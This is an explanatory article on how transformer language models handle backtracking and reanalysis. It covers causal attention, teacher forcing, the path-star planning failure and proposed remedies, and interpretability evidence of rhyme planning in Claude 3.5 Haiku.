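# Backtracking and reanalysis in transformer language models that predict one token at a time

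## How a language model reads and writes one token at a time

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability to every possible next piece. To write, it picks a piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and starts again with the longer text. GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral all work this way, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. Most such models use a transformer, a network design that dates from 2017.

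Nothing in that procedure goes backwards. People reading a confusing sentence look back at its beginning, and people writing one cross words out. Some critics suspect that a program with neither habit can only improvise. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this a "small but growing belief" and note that it has mostly circulated as an informal view. Whether it is right depends on what exactly a model cannot undo, and the easiest way to see that is to follow one sentence through the machinery:

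> While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods.

Most readers first think the man hunted the deer. But *ran* needs a subject, and only *the deer* can be it, so the man must have been hunting something else, or nothing in particular. A garden-path sentence is one whose beginning suggests a reading that a later word rules out. Here *ran* is the disambiguating word, and replacing the first reading with the second is called reanalysis. Ding (2026) uses this sentence in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* to study what happens to the first reading inside a model.

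### Tokens, layers and states

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes the usual scheme, which uses a fixed vocabulary of common word segments. A frequent word like *is* often has its own token, while other words are split into pieces such as *cious* or *ing*. For simplicity, we count each word of the example as one token, which gives ten tokens, with *deer* sixth and *ran* seventh.

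The model first swaps each token for a vector, a long list of numbers that it learned in training. GPT-2 and similar models add a second vector for the position:

$$h_i^{(0)} = E[x_i] + P[i]$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $E$ is a table of token vectors and $P$ is a table of position vectors. In the example, *the* occurs at positions 2, 5 and 9, with the same vector from $E$ but a different vector from $P$ at each position. At this point the vector for *deer* contains no information about men or hunting.

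The model adds context through its layers, each of which takes the whole row of vectors and updates every vector in it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the transformer chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, give 12 to 96 layers as the common range, with more in recent models. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, has 126 layers, and each of its vectors holds 16,384 numbers. A token's state consists of all the vectors the model computes for it, from the bottom layer to the top. After the last layer, the model uses the top vector at position $i$ to compute the probability of each token in the vocabulary appearing at position $i+1$. The model therefore predicts what follows *deer* from the state of *deer*.

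A layer has two main parts. One is a small network that transforms each position's vector separately. The other is attention, the only part that carries information from one position to another. Attention multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value.

$$q_i = h_i W^Q, \qquad k_i = h_i W^K, \qquad v_i = h_i W^V$$

The query belongs to a token in its role as the one looking things up. The key is what other tokens compare their queries with, and the value is what they take away if the comparison goes well. The result for position $i$ is

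$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one, so $a_i$ is a weighted average of the values, with the most weight on those whose keys best match the query. Dividing by the square root of $d$, the length of the key vectors, keeps the exponentials from growing too large. In practice, each layer runs many of these lookups in parallel (128 in Llama 3.1 405B), combines the results, and adds them to the vector already at that position.

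### Why "ran" cannot change the state of "deer"

The condition $j \le i$ under the sum is the part of the formula that matters most for backtracking. It means that each position can use only itself and earlier positions, a restriction called causal attention. The name refers to the assumption that future inputs should not affect past ones, according to *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024). In practice, the model computes a score for every pair of positions and then sets those with $j > i$ to minus infinity, which the exponential turns into a weight of zero. The rule is needed for training because, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, predicting the next word is trivial if the input already contains it.

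For *deer*, at position 6, the attention result is

$$a_6 = \sum_{j=1}^{6} \alpha_{6j}\, v_j$$

and *ran*, at position 7, appears neither in the sum nor in the denominators of the weights. That covers one layer. For the whole stack, write $F_\ell$ for everything layer $\ell$ does at this position:

$$h_6^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_6^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

Each vector on the right obeys the same kind of formula one layer down, with nothing beyond its own position in it, and at the bottom each vector depends only on its own token and place. So at every layer the state of *deer* is a function of the first six tokens and nothing else:

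$$h_6^{(\ell)}(\textit{While the man hunted the deer}) = h_6^{(\ell)}(\textit{While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods})$$

Phuong and Hutter give the general version, that the first $t$ outputs of masked attention depend only on the first $t$ inputs.

In *While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods*, *deer* is the object of *hunted*. Without *it*, *deer* is the subject of *ran* instead. The first six tokens are the same in both sentences, so the state of *deer* is exactly the same too. Adding a comma after *hunted* changes that state, because the comma comes before *deer*. Ding builds experiments on both facts.

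When a user submits a finished sentence, the hardware can process all ten positions at once, one layer after another, so it may process *ran* at the same time as *deer*. The state of *deer* is still the same as it would be if the text had ended at that word.

A token's state can be fixed without committing to one reading. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of *The chicken didn't cross the road because it*, which might continue with *was too tired* or *was too wide*. At *it*, the word could still refer to the chicken or the road, and the vector there may have aspects of both. Similarly, the state of *deer* could in principle carry some of both readings. The architecture prevents the model from updating that state once *ran* arrives, but it doesn't determine how much of each reading the state holds.

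### Stored keys and values

Because earlier states never change, a model generating text can compute them once and reuse them. It stores each token's key and value at every layer in the KV cache, and for each new token it computes only that token's own vectors. The causal rule keeps the earlier states fixed, though people sometimes attribute this to the cache. A program that discarded the cache and recomputed everything from the first token would get the same keys and values, but with more computation.

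When the model reaches *ran*, it computes a new query $q_7$ and compares it with the keys $k_1$ to $k_7$. The value it reads from *deer*, $v_6$, was computed without any information from *ran*. But the weight on $v_6$ depends on the new query, and position 7 does new computation on what it reads. In the layers above, the state of *ran* can therefore encode the corrected reading, in which the deer does the running. Each position from *into* onwards has access to both the old values at *the deer* and the newer ones at *ran*, which take the disambiguation into account. Ding observes that the architecture alone does not determine which of them later positions use. Finding out requires experiments that swap the states at one position and leave the others unchanged.

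### Training on the true text

In the main stage of training, which uses enormous amounts of text, the model adjusts its numbers to make the loss small. For a text of $n$ tokens the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n-1} \log P_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the model's learned numbers. Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the example, the term for *ran* is $-\log P_\theta(\textit{ran} \mid \textit{While the man hunted the deer})$, and it will be large if the model had expected a comma. Researchers who compare models with human readers use this same quantity under the name surprisal.

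The objective looks short-sighted, with one word at stake in each term. One defence of it rests on the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over texts whatsoever:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

If a model had every factor on the right exactly correct, sampling from it token by token would produce whole texts with exactly the right frequencies, including proofs, sonnets and well-planned essays in the proportions in which people write them. Bachmann and Nagarajan present this as the most tempting defence of next-token prediction, and it is mathematically correct. Given the beginning of a text, the correct probability of a next token is the total probability of all the complete texts that continue with that token, so exact next-token probabilities already reflect where those texts go.

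The training signal also reaches back more than one step. The prediction made at *ran* depends on the stored key and value of *deer*, so training the model to predict *into* better also adjusts how it computes the state of *deer*. Training can therefore favour states that are useful several words later, but whether it does so enough for planning is an empirical question.

No real model gets every factor right. Bachmann and Nagarajan illustrate the standard worry with a calculation. If a model has a 1% chance of a wrong token at each step, and only one answer is acceptable, the chance of at least one error within 200 tokens is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or more than 86%. This risk is hard to see in the loss. Cundy and Ermon (2023), in *SequenceMatch*, analyze a similar chain and find that the part of the loss due to such errors grows only in proportion to the number of steps times the error rate, while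 the chance of avoiding any error shrinks exponentially.

The calculation treats any error as final. A model that backtracked, noticing the error and repairing it, would do much better than the formula suggests.

### Writing from its own text

What a model learns about repairing its mistakes depends on what it reads in training, which differs from what it reads in use. At each position in training, the model sees the true earlier tokens. If it gives most of its probability to a comma after *While the man hunted the deer*, but the next word is *ran*, it is penalized for giving *ran* too little probability. It then receives *ran* as input anyway and has to predict *into*. Jurafsky and Martin define teacher forcing as always giving the model the correct history instead of its own best guess. Together with causal attention, teacher forcing makes training efficient, because one run over a sentence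 yields a prediction at every position, each made without access to the later words.

During generation, the model has no correct text to follow. It samples a token from its probabilities, adds it to the text and reads the result. If it samples the comma, the comma stays in the context, and the story continues with the man having hunted the deer. A poor choice stays in the context too, and the model computes the probabilities for the next token in the same way as before. A setting called temperature controls how often the model samples less probable tokens, but at any setting it continues from the token it picked.

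Cundy and Ermon conclude that the loss leaves the model's behaviour on texts that never occur in the training data "essentially undetermined", because it weights each text by how often it occurs there. A half-finished answer with a mistake in it may well be such a text. This argument about the objective has limits, though, since ordinary web text contains many examples of people noticing their own mistakes. Chatbots also go through further training. Jurafsky and Martin describe a stage that uses the same loss on instructions and good responses, followed by one that uses reinforcement learning or similar methods to favour continuations people prefer over ones they reject.

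Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that training and generation should be considered separately, because either can fail without the other. A model that has learned nearly perfect next-token probabilities can still accumulate errors during generation, and a program wrapped around it could check its output and retry. A more worrying possibility, which they demonstrate with a path-finding puzzle, is that teacher forcing itself stops a model from learning the right probabilities.

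### What "single pass" means

These models are often called single-pass systems, which is accurate for one token. Llama 3.1 405B applies 126 layers to get from a token to a prediction, whether the next word is obvious or the answer to a hard sum. Information moves only upwards through the layers. Each position uses what other positions computed at the layer below. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps that each depend on the last the model can complete before it has to output something.

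The phrase is misleading for a text as a whole. Each new token starts another pass through all the layers, with new queries that can attend to every earlier position. By the end of the example sentence, the model has had ten chances to attend to *While*. Each token the model writes also becomes input to the first layer, so a result that took all 126 layers to reach can be the starting point for 126 more. This is why writing out intermediate steps helps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) states its main claim in its title, and *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes "thinking in tokens" as spending computation to gain expressive power, which means the network can solve a wider range of problems.

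However, choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 passes only about 17 bits back to the model's first layer. The rest of what the model computed at that position stays available through the stored keys and values, but later positions can read these only at the layer where the model stored them.

### Models that see both sides of a word

Some transformers don't use causal attention. BERT, a model for analysing text, has no causal mask, so the state of *deer* can draw on *ran* from the first layer on. It is trained to fill in blanked-out words using the context on both sides. The drawback is that models of this family don't write text, and Jurafsky and Martin note that people use them mostly for jobs such as classification.

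A left-to-right model can get some of the same benefit from reading the sentence twice. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) explains why. If the example appears twice in a row, the second *deer* is at position 16 and can attend to the first *ran* at position 7. Every token of the second copy has the whole sentence to its left. Repetition doesn't change the first copy, where the first *deer* is still computed without access to *ran*.

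Others have tried to loosen the rule. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys*, argue that fixed keys and values can make garden-path sentences hard for models, and give *the old man the boat* as an example. In their design, half of each earlier token's key stays fixed, and the model updates the other half as new text arrives. It still never uses words it has not yet reached. The change lowered the model's average surprisal on held-out text and improved its results on a range of other tasks, though such general gains are weak evidence about garden paths in particular. The values also stay fixed, so a later word can change how much attention *deer* receives but not the content that other positions take from it. Song and colleagues also mention a more radical model that recomputes every earlier state at each step. The computation it needs for a whole text grows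 with the cube of the text's length, which makes it hard to scale up.

### Three things called backtracking

Researchers use the word "backtracking" for at least three different operations, and the standard architecture treats them differently.

Reanalysis changes the interpretation of a text without changing the text itself. Once the model reads *ran*, its states from that position on represent the deer as the one running. Causal attention allows this new reading only at *ran* and later positions, so the model cannot correct the mistaken reading in the state of *deer*.

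A written correction is new text that takes back or repairs earlier text, as in *The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday.* The architecture permits this too. The model only has to give enough probability to a word like *correction* or *wait* at the right moment. *Thursday* remains in the context with its stored keys and values unchanged, and later positions can attend to either day.

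Deletion removes tokens, so that whatever comes afterwards no longer depends on them. The standard way of generating text excludes it: every step in Phuong and Hutter's procedure adds a token, and no step takes one away. But the obstacle is the procedure and not the attention formula, and Cundy and Ermon get round it by giving the model a backspace action. When the model picks it, the program drops the last token and rolls back the stored keys and values, at almost no cost. Causal attention actually makes this easy. No earlier state ever depended on the deleted token, so there is nothing to repair. (Diffusion models, which work on many positions of a text at once, offer another route.)

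The difference between correcting and deleting matters in practice because applications often update a model by adding a correction to its context. Ding argues that this is less effective than deleting, since the correction changes what later positions compute but leaves the earlier representation in place.

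## How next-token training fails on a simple path-finding task

Bachmann and Nagarajan built a path-finding puzzle small enough to solve by hand. Teacher forcing harms learning on this puzzle because a model can use each revealed token to get the next one and never learn how to find the first.

### The path-star task

A path-star graph has a start node in the middle and several arms leading outwards. The arms have equal length and never meet. The outer end of one arm is the goal, and the task is to write the path from the start to the goal. This graph has five arms, with four nodes on each after the start:

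```
17 → 8  → 41 → 93 → 62
17 → 55 → 20 → 3  → 76
17 → 34 → 88 → 12 → 49
17 → 71 → 5  → 66 → 29
17 → 90 → 37 → 14 → 58
```

If the goal is 62, the answer is *17 8 41 93 62*. But the model doesn't get the arms laid out like this. Its prompt lists the 20 edges in random order, each as a pair with the node nearer the start first, and then gives the start and the goal:

> 88 12, 17 55, 93 62, 5 66, … , 17 8; start 17, goal 62

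Every graph gets new random labels between 0 and 99, so remembering one graph doesn't help with the next. Bachmann and Nagarajan write this size as $G_{5,5}$ because they count the start as the first of five nodes on each arm.

The easy way to solve it is to work backward from the end, because there is only one edge to follow at each step. Tracing back from 62 gives 93, then 41, 8 and 17. But the answer has to begin at the other end, so a model that writes *8* for the right reason must have traced the arm back inside its layers before writing any of it.

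### How copying replaces looking ahead

During training, the model reads the true path one node at a time. The table shows what it must predict at each step and which edges in the prompt start at the node it just read.

| Path so far | Next node | Edges that begin at the last node |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 8 | 17 8, 17 55, 17 34, 17 71, 17 90 |
| 17 8 | 41 | 8 41 |
| 17 8 41 | 93 | 41 93 |
| 17 8 41 93 | 62 | 93 62 |

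From the second row on, the model can predict the next node by finding the edge that begins with the last node and copying the node at its other end. A very simple attention circuit can do this. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this rule the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Here, the cue is the true previous node, which teacher forcing supplies.

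Without that cue, predicting the later nodes would be useful training. Predicting 93 from the prompt alone takes one lookup backwards from the goal, predicting 41 takes two, and predicting 8 takes three, so a model could learn these in order of difficulty. Once it can copy, though, its loss on the later nodes is close to zero, so they provide almost no training signal for learning the lookups.

Only the loss on the first node, $-\log P(8 \mid \text{prompt})$, remains. To reduce it properly, the model has to chain three backward lookups, and getting only one or two of them right doesn't lower the loss. With ten candidate operations for each lookup, there would be $10^3$ possible chains, only one of which would give the right node. In general, a blind search over $k$ steps with a set $C$ of candidate operations has $|C|^k$ chains to try. Bachmann and Nagarajan concede that this can overstate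 the difficulty. A network inclined to reuse the same operation at every step would have only ten options to try.

### 80% of the tokens, 20% of the paths

Suppose a model picks one of the five first nodes at random and copies the rest. Leaving out the start, which it only has to repeat from the prompt, its expected accuracy per token under teacher forcing is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{5} + 1 + 1 + 1}{4} = 80\%$$

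When it writes on its own, its chance of producing the whole path is

$$\tfrac{1}{5} \times 1 \times 1 \times 1 = 20\%$$

During training, a wrong first prediction causes only one wrong token, because the model's next input is the correct node, 8, whatever it predicted. When the model is used, its next input is its own prediction. If that prediction is 55, it goes on to write *17 55 20 3 76*. Each step follows a real edge, but the path ends at 76 instead of 62, the goal given in the prompt.

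A model can also reach a low loss by copying, without looking ahead. Spreading probability evenly over 100 labels gives a loss of $4 \ln 100 \approx 18.4$ per path. Guessing evenly among the five possible first nodes and copying the rest reduces the loss to $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$, a drop of about 91%.

Still, a model that plans would have zero loss, which is lower than the copier's. The chain rule holds, but the copier gets one factor wrong, giving 8 a probability of 0.2 when the correct value is 1. Training rewards local coherence only in the sense that local rules are easy to find and remove most of the loss. In this puzzle, learning those rules also removes the training signal from which the model could have learned the rest.

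### What the experiments found

Bachmann and Nagarajan generated 200,000 examples for each graph size and tested on new graphs of the same size, so unfamiliar lengths can't explain a failure. They trained three models: GPT-Mini, a 12-layer transformer with no pretraining; GPT-2 large, a pretrained 36-layer transformer; and Mamba, a recurrent network without attention.

On new graphs, all three models did about as well as picking an arm at random. With arms of the length in the example, they got 48.5% to 49.8% of paths right when there were two arms, 19.1% to 20.2% with five, and 8.1% to 10.3% with ten. With twenty arms, they did worse than chance and didn't fit even the training data well. On the smaller graphs they fit the training data perfectly, which means they had memorized the first nodes. Training the models that took less compute for up to 500 passes through the data didn't help.

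More data doesn't help either. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) trained small transformers on 100 million new graphs generated during training, and they still failed on graphs with only nine nodes.

Bachmann and Nagarajan then changed one thing at a time to find the cause. These are their results for five arms, in percent:

| Test | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 large | Mamba |
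|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training: whole path correct | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| Standard training: follows the arm from a random first node | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Trained to write the path in reverse | 100 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Trained without revealed answers | 0.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |

For the second row, they put a random neighbour of the start into the model's answer and let the model continue. The models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal, as we would expect if they were copying.

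The models in the third row were trained to write the goal first and the start last. A single lookup then finds each node from the previous one, which removes nearly all the difficulty. So these models can learn to step backwards. But because they write down each step, the test doesn't show that they can chain several backward steps before writing anything.

Removing the shortcut makes the right solution possible to learn but still hard, and only one of the three models in the last row learned it. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the revealed nodes with a dummy token, so the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt. GPT-2 large reached 99%, and its accuracy rose first on the later nodes, as one would expect if it was learning to work back from the goal. The other two models couldn't fit the training data, and GPT-2 large scored zero on a graph with two arms of length 20.

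When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 large to predict only the first node, its accuracy was still just 18.9%. The first node is therefore hard to learn on its own, and the shortcut does harm by removing the help that the later nodes would have given, rather than by drawing the model towards a bad solution.

The problem isn't compounding errors either, because a model given the correct first node almost always finishes the path, even with arms of length 40. A program could check whether the path ends at the goal and, if not, run the model again. With five arms, it would need five attempts on average. Bachmann and Nagarajan's conclusion that no wrapper that checks answers and backtracks could repair the failure is therefore too strong for this puzzle. But the program would be doing the searching, and with five options at each of ten steps, there would be almost ten million possible paths.

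### Whether copying is really to blame

Frydenlund found several ways to make the task learnable while leaving the shortcut in place. In one, the training prompt gives a random node on the correct arm instead of always giving the end of the arm. The first node is then one lookup away if the prompt gives 41 and two if it gives 93. Small transformers trained this way with ordinary teacher forcing learned to solve the standard task, at least on small graphs. Mixing arms of different lengths also worked, as did training on a certain kind of branching tree and testing on stars.

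Frydenlund argues that these changes work by breaking the task into parts. Bachmann and Nagarajan's version contains only the hardest case, and copying lets the model skip the easier ones that the later nodes could have provided. Blanking out some of the revealed nodes restores these easier cases, which would also explain why training without revealed answers can work. This account seems better because it explains the successes in which the model could still copy. However, every method failed as the arms grew longer or more numerous, and under conditions closer to the original ones the random-node method worked in only 3 of 20 runs.

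Causal attention accounts for part of the difficulty. When Frydenlund listed each arm's edges in order from the start outwards, still mixed in with the other arms' edges, the standard task became learnable. In that order, *17 8*, *8 41* and *41 93* come before *93 62*, so the state of 62 can already record that its arm began with 8. In a random order, *93 62* may come first. The state of 62 is then fixed without that information, just as the state of *deer* is fixed before *ran*, and some later position has to combine the edges.

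Another result casts doubt on whether this is a failure of planning. Frydenlund had models begin by writing each arm's first node next to its last. This involves no choice, because a model given 8 only has to follow the arm to 62. Yet only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. The models identified the first nodes and the end nodes but couldn't match them up. The hard part seems to be chaining several lookups without writing them down, whether or not there is a decision to make. Frydenlund's earlier paper, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), had proved that a transformer can do this with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the path length, so training usually fails to find a solution that the architecture can represent.

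### Predicting several tokens at once

If predicting one token at a time leaves the model with too easy a lesson, an obvious remedy is to ask for more. In multi-token prediction, the model has $k$ outputs at each position and uses them to predict the next $k$ tokens. Its loss at position $t$ is the average over the outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\frac{\log P_1(x_{t+1}) + \log P_2(x_{t+2}) + \dots + \log P_k(x_{t+k})}{k}$$

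Here $P_1$ to $P_k$ are the probabilities that the outputs give after the model has read the first $t$ tokens.

After reading 17, a model with $k=2$ must predict both 8 and 41. It can't copy 41 from the edge *8 41*, because it hasn't been given 8 as the next node. Generation uses only the first output, so it works exactly as before.

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on star graphs with two arms. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they added, but predicting one extra token gave 100% with half a million examples. They also tried a binary tree, in which every node on the way to the goal branches, so copying the next node no longer works. Next-token training began to learn this task, and improved with more data and larger models. Multi-token prediction still did better in most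 settings, so it must do more than block the copying shortcut.

Their proof of how it helps concerns the smallest interesting case, two arms with two nodes each after the start. One of their examples has this prompt:

> 3 7, 6 0, 7 2, 3 6; goal 0, start 3

The correct path is *3 6 0*, and the model has to predict 6 at the last position, where it has just read the start. It can do so in two layers:

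1. In the first layer, the last position attends to the one before it and picks up the goal, 0. The 0 in the edge *6 0* also attends one position back, and picks up 6.
2. In the second layer, the last position looks for 0 in the edge list and reads what the first layer stored there, which is 6.

This is backward tracing, and it obeys causal attention throughout. A network trained on next tokens alone could hold the same circuit, but the extra output changes how training reaches it. In the simplified model, that output reads directly from the first layer and has to predict 0, the token two steps ahead. Since the goal is always one position back, training strengthens the link to that position. The second layer then has a fairly simple matching problem.

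With next-token loss alone, the training signal reaches the first layer only through the second layer, which hasn't learned anything yet and averages over all positions. The answer, 6, is somewhere in the edge list but never one position back, so the gradient weakens the link to the previous position, which the solution depends on.

The proof relies on some convenient assumptions. Huang and colleagues fix parts of the network by hand, train the layers in separate phases, and use arms short enough that looking two tokens ahead reaches the goal. They did find similar attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer transformer on larger stars. But when the arms are longer, the second token ahead is only an intermediate node, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

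### Easier and richer targets

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, suspected that naming the exact token several steps ahead is too hard to be a good lesson. In their method, token-order prediction, the model ranks the tokens in its vocabulary by how soon each will next appear. After 17, it should put 8 above 41, 41 above 93 and 93 above 62, with everything else below. It learns this alongside ordinary next-token prediction. They compared the methods on four sizes of star, with these percentages of correct paths:

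| Training | 3 arms, length 3 | 3 arms, length 5 | 5 arms, length 3 | 5 arms, length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 33.8 | 32.5 | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| Next two tokens | 100 | 59.0 | 19.6 | 0.1 |
| Next four tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 19.5 |
| Next token and token order | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Two tokens were enough only for the smallest graph, and four were not enough for the largest. The models that scored 0.1 were so far below chance that they probably hadn't learned to copy either. Ranking also worked best of the methods Frydenlund tried for predicting future tokens, but it too failed on larger graphs.

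*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict its own states. During training, a small extra network takes the top-layer state at one position and the next token, and predicts the top-layer state at the next position. Because that next state determines the model's later predictions, earlier states can come to carry information about later tokens. The extra network can be discarded after training.

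Teoh and colleagues kept the original 200,000 examples and 100 labels. Their method scored close to 100% on all three graphs tested, the largest with seven arms of length seven, and none of the other methods did so on all three. They point out that two of the other methods had done better in earlier papers, which used 50 labels and fresh graphs at every step. Scores from different papers are hard to compare because results on this task depend so much on such details.

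Latent lookahead changes how the model generates text as well as how it trains. In *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), the model feeds its top-layer state back in as the next input several times before it commits to a token. Training pushes each hidden step towards the corresponding real token. The steps can attend to one another in both directions, so a guess about the third token can change the guess about the first before the model outputs either. Ordinary causal attention does not allow this kind of revision.

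The latent lookahead experiments did not include path-star graphs. On 4×4 Sudoku, the method raised accuracy from 78.0% to 93.5%, while an ordinary transformer with 32 layers instead of two reached only 80.0%. Accuracy rose from 12.5% to 35.5% on full 9×9 Sudoku and from 18.5% to 21.5% on mazes. Adding latent lookahead to small pretrained language models gave mixed results on mathematics and logic, about level with ordinary training.

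Another option is to use a model that doesn't write from left to right. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports that a left-to-right model stayed at chance on the five-arm graph, while several of these alternatives reached near-perfect accuracy, though some runs got stuck.

### From star graphs to ordinary text

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that fiction has the same structure. In a novel, for example, a friend might turn traitor and later be revealed as a double agent, which resolves the plot. The novelist had to decide on the secret before writing the betrayal. They argue that a model given the true preceding text during training can predict the resolution from the revelation just before it, and may never learn that the betrayal depended on these later events. It would then write arbitrary twists and force explanations on them afterwards.

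They present this as a conjecture. They did not test stories or very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to everyday text generation. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) is less careful. It traces many core weaknesses of language models to the next-token objective and cites the path-finding failure as part of its case.

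There are good reasons to doubt that this failure carries over so directly to ordinary text. On a star graph, a model can predict every later node with certainty by copying, so it stops learning anything from those nodes. No such rule predicts the end of a novel. A model that had worked out the plot would still predict the later chapters better than one that hadn't, so training would keep reinforcing that ability. Ordinary text also has dependencies of every length, from the next word to the next chapter, which is the range of difficulty that Frydenlund found missing from the star-graph task. Its words also have meanings, unlike the arbitrary node labels.

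*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that models do find the path in a star graph when they have memorized the graph during training instead of reading it from the prompt.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiment with three-digit addition is a milder case. The first digit of a sum can depend on a carry from the last digits, so writing it first requires some lookahead. A small transformer needed more examples to learn addition in the normal order than in reverse, and training without revealed answers needed a number in between. The normal order seems to make learning addition slower but not impossible.

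The methods that fix next-token training's planning failure on star graphs have so far brought only small gains on ordinary text. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks was 59.2% with next-latent prediction and 58.8% with next-token training, and multi-token prediction brought no improvement. If next-token training severely impaired planning in ordinary text, these methods should have brought large gains.

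Zuhri and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion parameters. Token-order prediction beat next-token training on most general benchmarks, scoring 30.9% against 24.3% on one set of trivia questions. But after further training on mathematics and code, where looking ahead ought to help, the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than its next-token counterpart on one of two mathematics tests and one of two coding tests.

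This is weak evidence against the conjecture, because most of these benchmarks require a short answer or a choice between options. A model could do well on them and still be unable to plan a story. It is more informative to look inside a trained model while it writes something that needs a plan, such as a line that must rhyme.

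## Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A model that can't erase the tokens it has already produced could still avoid dead ends by planning ahead. In 2025, Anthropic researchers looked for signs of such planning in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, *He saw a carrot and had to grab it*, and the model added *His hunger was like a starving rabbit*.

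The model could have written a sensible line with no ending in mind and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, which is what the researchers expected. Or it could have had *rabbit* in mind from the start and written a line that led there.

### Rabbit, habit and green

The individual numbers in a state rarely mean anything on their own, so the researchers trained a second network, called a transcoder, to break the model's computation into features. Features are patterns that mostly appear with one recognizable concept. One feature might be active wherever a text concerns rabbits, another wherever a word has a certain sound. The researchers then worked backwards from the output *rabbit* to see which features had contributed to it.

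Several important features were active at the line break after the first line, before the model had written any of the second. Features for the sound of *it*, active on that word, activated features at the line break for two candidate endings, *rabbit* and *habit*. Attention made these features available to later positions, and just before the last word they raised the probability of *rabbit*.

To check that the model used these features, the researchers changed them. When they suppressed the *rabbit* feature, the model ended its line with *habit* much more often, as in *His hunger was a powerful habit*. They also suppressed the features for both candidates and inserted one for *green* from a different poem. They tried this at different tokens, one at a time, and it affected the final word only when they did it at the line break.

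The middle of the line changed too. In the original, the *rabbit* features supported features for comparisons, which made *like* more probable. The line needs *like* to compare hunger to a rabbit, but it can call hunger a habit directly.

In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted *rabbit* or *green*, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. One poem began *The silver moon casts its gentle light*. With *green* inserted, the next line was *Upon the meadow's verdant green*, and with *rabbit* it was *Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit*. The 70% counts only final words. The researchers give examples like these of the model rebuilding the rest of the line, but don't report how often it did so. They found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't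 always plan.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) objects that all this evidence comes from a few persuasive examples in one closed model, which outsiders can't check.

### How the loss on a later word shapes an earlier state

At the line break, the model has to predict *His*, and information that the line will end in *rabbit* hardly helps with that. But later positions can attend to the line break, so the loss on *rabbit* also trains the state there, just as the loss on *into* trains the state at *deer*.

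Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this out. Suppose each position $i$ had its own copy $\theta_i$ of the model's learned numbers, and let $\ell_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at position $j$. Since all the copies are really the same $\theta$, the gradient, which determines how training changes the model, is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

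The terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction at the same position. The terms with $j > i$ change the computation at one position to improve a later prediction. If $i$ is the line break and $j$ is the word *starving*, the term pushes the state at the line break towards values that make *rabbit* more probable. Causal attention rules out terms with $j < i$.

The words before the rhyme add to this pressure. People who write couplets choose those words to reach the rhyme, so a model that has guessed the rhyme can predict them better.

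Teacher forcing probably weakens the incentive to plan. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out that a model that fails to predict *an* before *accountant* is given *an* anyway during training, so it loses little. They suggest that reinforcement learning may give a model more reason to plan, because it has to continue from its own text. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on planning than their base versions, though they didn't isolate the cause.

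### Prepared for later, or useful by accident

A state that helps predict a later word may not have developed for that purpose. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes information for use at a later position, even though it doesn't help at the current one. In breadcrumbs, the model computes information to predict the next word, and the same information happens to be useful later. For example, a state that records the topic of a text helps predict both the next word and much later words.

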